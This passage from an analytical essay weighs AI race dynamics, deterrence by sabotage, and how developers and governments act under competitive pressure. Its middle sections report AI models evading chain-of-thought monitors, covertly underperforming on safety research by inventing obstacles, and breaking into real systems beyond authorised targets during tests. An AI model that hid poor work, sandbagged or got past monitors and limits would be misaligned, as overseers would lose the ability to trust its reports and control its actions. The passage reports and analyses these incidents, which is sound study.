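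Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could be over before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts allow months or years for a recursion to produce superintelligence, and that if waiting for one to begin proved too late, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

### Threats that may not deter

Sabotage might also fail. Abecassis reports that in war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down but stopped neither. He stresses that he has seen only a few. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in a 2025 commentary for RAND that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats this view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

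Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier to disrupt than this suggests, because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily. A developer could protect them better, but this would take time and money it needs for the race.

In any case, a state may be afraid to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American officials expected this, they would have little reason to stop racing.

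The most damaging criticism is that a state gains little by obeying the threat. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues observe that a state that halts its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 10 to a state, losing the project either way is worth 0, and the state has a 20 per cent chance of escaping sabotage. Racing is then worth 2 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the threat doesn't deter the state even though sabotage would usually succeed.

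The threatening state could change this result in two ways. It could promise to punish the racer as well as disrupt its project, but Abecassis warns that this makes escalation more likely. Or it could offer to stop its own project in return. If mutual restraint is worth 5, the racer should stop unless its chance of escaping disruption is above 50 per cent. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too. MAIM therefore works much better for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

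Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined racer. It would encourage the racer to choose less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. A racer that refused all inspections and talks would also reveal its intentions.

### How likely an attack is

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways pressure for preventive war could build. They judge war unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

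A country that already had AGI might be more willing to attack than one that was losing the race, even though the losing country has more to fear. The country with AGI would know what the technology could do, and might hope that its new capabilities would protect it from retaliation. A country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to risk war over a system that might never work. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of an attack would continue after one country had won the race.

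According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND researchers think an attack is most likely if leaders believe the first mover's gains will be decisive, rapid and lasting. RAND's exercises suggest this belief affects what officials would do. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's usual procedures.

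Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these rough estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its designers expect. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down.

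Delaney's figures are one researcher's guesses. They include sabotage that falls far short of war, so they don't contradict Burdette and Demelash. Countries have begun to treat data centres as military targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country could respond with nuclear weapons.

### Whether the threat slows deployment or hurries it

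Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM to give everyone more time. If no state can make a sudden bid for dominance, none has to launch an unverified system to prevent a rival's bid. But Mazarr and his co-authors argue that a country could also escape the threat of attack by reaching superintelligence before its rivals struck, because it could then stop them.

The earlier worked example shows when each effect is stronger. A leader with an enmity of 0.5 valued launching immediately at 0.80, launching after a full delay at 0.98, and a launch by its rival at 0.35. Suppose an attack would end the leader's project and let the rival launch instead. The chances of attack in the table are invented, and the values exclude damage from the attack itself.

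| Situation | Chance of attack if the leader waits | Chance of attack if it hurries | Value of waiting | Value of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 0% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| The rival can recognise a rush to launch | 10% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| The rival attacks at random | 50% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| A secret rush usually escapes attack | 50% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The threat makes an early launch more attractive only in the last row, where hurrying greatly reduces the chance of being attacked. If hurrying removed that chance completely, the leader would launch early whenever waiting carried more than a 29 per cent risk of attack. MAIM promotes safety if rivals can tell careful work from a rush to launch and attack only when they see a rush.

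At present they would struggle to do so, since satellite images don't show what goes on inside a data centre. The United States could also reject MAIM, and Wildeford and Delaney describe how it might protect its projects, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would make the race more like the one in the table's last row.

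The tighter security Aschenbrenner wants for American laboratories would make them harder for rivals to watch and disrupt. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might therefore oppose the highest level of security. But weaker security would also make the models easier for everyone else to steal.

While visibility remains as poor as it is today, MAIM seems more likely to reward secrecy and speed than to remove the incentive to deploy unverified AI. Mazarr and his co-authors feared that it would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Reliable inspections could change this assessment, but they would require much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary at first.

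The possible outcomes correspond to different versions of Type-2a. Like the scientists in Castle Bravissimo, a leader that launches an untested system to avoid sabotage accepts a risk to everyone because it fears what a rival will do. A country that attacks to prevent or preserve a monopoly is closer to Bostrom's safe first strike, except that it can't count on surviving if its target has nuclear weapons. Sabotage that only delays a project would do too little harm to be a Type-2a case. If the threat held both sides back, the result would resemble the Cold War after the superpowers had secure second-strike forces. The vulnerability would remain, and the peace would last only as long as AI projects stayed easy to find and disrupt.

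Some critics want to reduce the fear rather than organise the threats. Abecassis would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals can monitor more easily. This would leave more time to respond, but both countries would have to give up some of AI's benefits. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment of total victory. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or restrict it.

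A leader that could survive sabotage would have less reason to launch its AI before it was ready. But the same protection would make it harder to stop a leader that wanted to launch early to gain a decisive advantage.

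## What governments and companies have done under competitive pressure

AI companies already release models without good evidence that those models pursue the intended goals. The race models predict this, but it does not prove that anyone is racing for a decisive strategic advantage. A developer might deploy an unverified system for any of these reasons, or for a mixture of them:

- Decisive advantage: the developer or its government thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else.
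- Commercial rivalry: the developer fears losing customers, investors and staff to another company.
- Confidence: the developer thinks the system is too weak, or its safeguards too strong, for a release to do great harm.

The hope of a decisive advantage fits Bostrom's Type-2a most directly. Commercial rivalry can also create a Type-2a vulnerability if the system is dangerous enough, because Bostrom counts money among the ordinary motives. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe is closer to his Type-0.

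### What companies know when they release a model

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, as Chen reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. A model at that level could create new ways for severe harm to occur if people misused it or controlled it badly. OpenAI released Astra two days later and said that it outperformed every rival, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

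OpenAI had some reassuring evidence from one of its tests, which is based on the Hugging Face incident and checks whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI found that Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time.

But Astra was also harder to check. OpenAI found that it could evade software that monitors its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Most of the evidence for this came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in tests overall.

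On 4 November OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research, without telling the staff who had assigned the work. OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent when the aim was to make AI more capable. Sol had shown essentially no gap.

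OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to use a lead over competitors to work on safety, since AI systems would do much of that work. If all of the work fell short by the same proportion, six months of safety research would produce less than four months' worth of progress.

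Rare failures are hard to find by testing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. TechSpot reports that these incidents spanned six runs, or about one in 23,500. If failures happened at random at that rate, a developer would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The rate could be much higher in runs where a model had a real opportunity to misbehave.

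In each case Claude was trying to retrieve hidden information from another machine, a common computer security exercise. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide the behaviour.

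The configuration error doesn't explain all of the unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given it access. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public versions. Anthropic later agreed to let METR investigate the company's own incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

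Looking inside a model might one day reveal its goals more directly than watching its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team has tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them. But on 3 December 2026 the team's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

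By the definition used here, companies are deploying unverified AI. They do so largely because they are confident that safeguards will contain models they know are imperfect. OpenAI's launch-day boast about its rivals suggests that commercial rivalry also played a part. Neither company needed to believe that a decisive advantage was at stake to act as it did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The leading companies have published rules for handling dangerous models. As Brundage noted, the rules have allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most:

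- September 2023: Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.
- October 2024: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.
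- February 2026: Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It now separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Time magazine reported that, under the 2026 policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. This rule resembles Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the front-runner can pause only when it is far enough ahead.

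In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

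These clauses make each company's promise of restraint conditional on the restraint of others, as in a trust dilemma. The promises can fail even if no company intends a race. One careless developer could be enough, and each company that followed it would give the next another reason to relax.

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses partly by arguing that matching a reckless rival would add little risk. This argument is reasonable for misuse, because a criminal who can already use one dangerous model gains less from a second. It is much weaker for loss of control, because each extra system adds its own chance of disaster.

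Anthropic's 2023 clause is the closest of these rules to the saviour premium because it concerned a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. The later clauses apply to any competitor, including another company in California. They show that companies expect competition to limit their caution, but they don't show whether the companies fear for national security or for their market share.

### Shorter tests and withheld models

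In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Testers had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of a later model had less than a week. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

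Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can quickly repeat a known experiment thousands of times, but they are less likely to replace two months of people trying things nobody had thought of. The pressure these people described came from other companies' releases, so commercial rivalry is the most natural explanation.

Companies have also held models back. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic lost a chance to be first and did not prevent the race, much as models of such races predict for a developer that waits alone.

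In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The decision suggests that competition does not always force an immediate public release. But a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it in its own research.

### The September 2026 slowdown

By September 2026, the disclosures about misbehaving models had made it harder for companies to appear confident. Hyams recounts in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These fears concern future systems more than present ones, so a company could hold them and still think its current model was safe to sell.

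Amodei then published his call for a slowdown. His firmest commitment, to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, would not necessarily slow the company's work. He also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

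President Trump replied on 13 September, comparing AI's critics to "very negative forces" warning of things that would not happen. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen's account of a Reuters report. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted a need for guardrails but said Congress would not lead the regulation of AI safety. He said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

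Five days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally colluded by publicly supporting a slowdown. Whatever the courts decide, the suit shows a practical obstacle to cooperation. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable agreement, and competition law is designed to prevent some such agreements. The government could solve this by setting one rule for all of them, but Trump and Johnson had just declined to take the lead.

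The companies have kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. These releases don't contradict Amodei's stated position, since he never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, but a company interested only in sales would have made them too. The call for a slowdown shows what company leaders say they want from others, but so far it provides little evidence of what they would give up themselves.

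### What the American government has done

In a January 2026 strategy, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race and told his department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. He wanted the department to be able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

Hegseth weighed the risk of a misaligned system against the risk of a faster rival and chose speed. The argument for launching an unverified superintelligence has the same form, but the systems he had in mind were far less powerful. A model that companies already sell to the public might give an army a first-mover advantage, but not a decisive one. The danger is that officials would apply the same rule to a system whose misalignment could be catastrophic.

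The United States also began to cooperate with China later in the year, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear what kinds of incidents would require a warning.

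The US and Chinese governments both confirmed the AI safety channel, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, according to Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

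US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing them could reduce the saviour premium. But according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

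Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would reduce the danger of a flash war, but it would not stop either country from training or deploying a superintelligence for research, or require anyone to verify it first.

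The leaders may have agreed to more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a deal on minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not describe them. Bessent mentioned unspecified safeguards on military use. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua that mentions no agreement on military decisions. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

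American chip policy is similarly mixed. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under licence, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide who rules the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the hardware to catch up. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration tightened its restrictions on more advanced chips and on Chinese customers' use of data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend the country against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

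These decisions suggest that American officials value a lead highly but have not decided how much it is worth. They cite national security as a reason not to regulate, and trade as a reason to sell chips. Hyams, who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, calls the argument about China "self-serving" and points out that many of those making it profit from AI's growth. Their financial interest makes their words weaker evidence of what they believe, though it doesn't make the argument false.

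### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of a race. When Amodei proposed slowing down while staying ahead of China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said this would hamper global governance of AI. After the Washington summit, China called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

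A country that is behind has good reason to say such things even if it hopes to win. Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages, which are mainly American. Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst, insisted that the United States would not be able to constrain China's progress, and neither he nor Xin proposed that China slow down.

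Domestic policy is better evidence, since it requires a government to commit resources. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy, which set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These goals fit a government that expects AI to make its factories and services more productive, rather than one relying entirely on a single breakthrough.

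China also regulates AI more tightly than the United States does in several areas. Hyams cites its rules on deepfakes and children, and a court ruling against replacing workers with AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for more control. A party that fears losing power to AI has a strong reason to avoid losing control of a superintelligence. It may also want to develop one first if it fears a foreign superintelligence even more.

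*America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Rapley thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does but does not intend to let American fears slow it down. He suggests that, in Beijing's view, a country worried about losing control of its own systems is free to stop building them.

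China's behaviour over chips partly supports this picture. Bessent said that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would probably buy every chip it could get. But smugglers still send large quantities of restricted chips to China, so some Chinese companies are in more of a hurry than the low H200 orders suggest.

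Some of those companies aim at superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. But Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers have released many of their models for anyone to download, which helps them win users from American competitors but is a poor way to build a lead that nobody can match. If China is racing for a decisive advantage, it would have to be doing so in secret projects that look quite different from its public industry.

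### Telling the motives apart

The same early release can follow from any of the three motives, so the useful evidence is what developers do when circumstances change.

| Observation | If the motive is decisive advantage | If the motive is commercial rivalry | If the developer is confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hurries a release | Progress by a foreign rival | A launch by any competitor | Good test results |
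| Response to a longer lead over foreign rivals | Spends some of it on testing | Keeps up with domestic competitors | Little change |
| Response to new evidence of danger | Continues if the rival is close | Continues if customers will accept it | Delays until the problem is fixed |
| Treatment of the best models | Keeps them secret and secure | Sells them as widely as possible | Sells them once they pass its tests |
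| Response to a testing rule for all domestic companies | Accepts it if the delay is shorter than the lead | Accepts it if it binds all competitors equally | Sees little need for it |

If a rule required every American company to spend the same extra months on testing, the companies' reactions would be especially good evidence of why they hurry. The rule would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged, so a company that hurries only because of its American competitors should welcome it. A company that hurries because it fears China should accept the rule as long as the delay is shorter than the American lead. A company that opposed even a short, equal delay would probably be confident in its models or unwilling to lose the revenue.

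Anthropic hopes the tighter chip controls will lengthen the American lead to a year or more. If they do, and companies still test new models for only days or weeks, fear of China will be a poor explanation for the short tests. If companies use the time to test for longer, Aschenbrenner and Amodei will have been right that a lead makes caution possible.

Evidence of danger should most change the plans of a company that was confident its models were safe. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI built a new test and Anthropic investigated its failures, as a company that had been too confident might do. Both then released new models within a few months. Outsiders would need to know what results would have stopped a release to judge whether the companies had fixed the problems or decided to accept them.

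To tell whether a company is racing or being cautious, outsiders need to know how it uses models before releasing them. A developer seeking a decisive advantage has the most to gain by rushing a model into its own research, and might delay selling it so that rivals could not copy it. Outsiders could mistake that delay for caution. Records of when staff first gave a model access to training code, and which tests it had passed by then, could distinguish such a delay from real caution, but companies seldom publish them.
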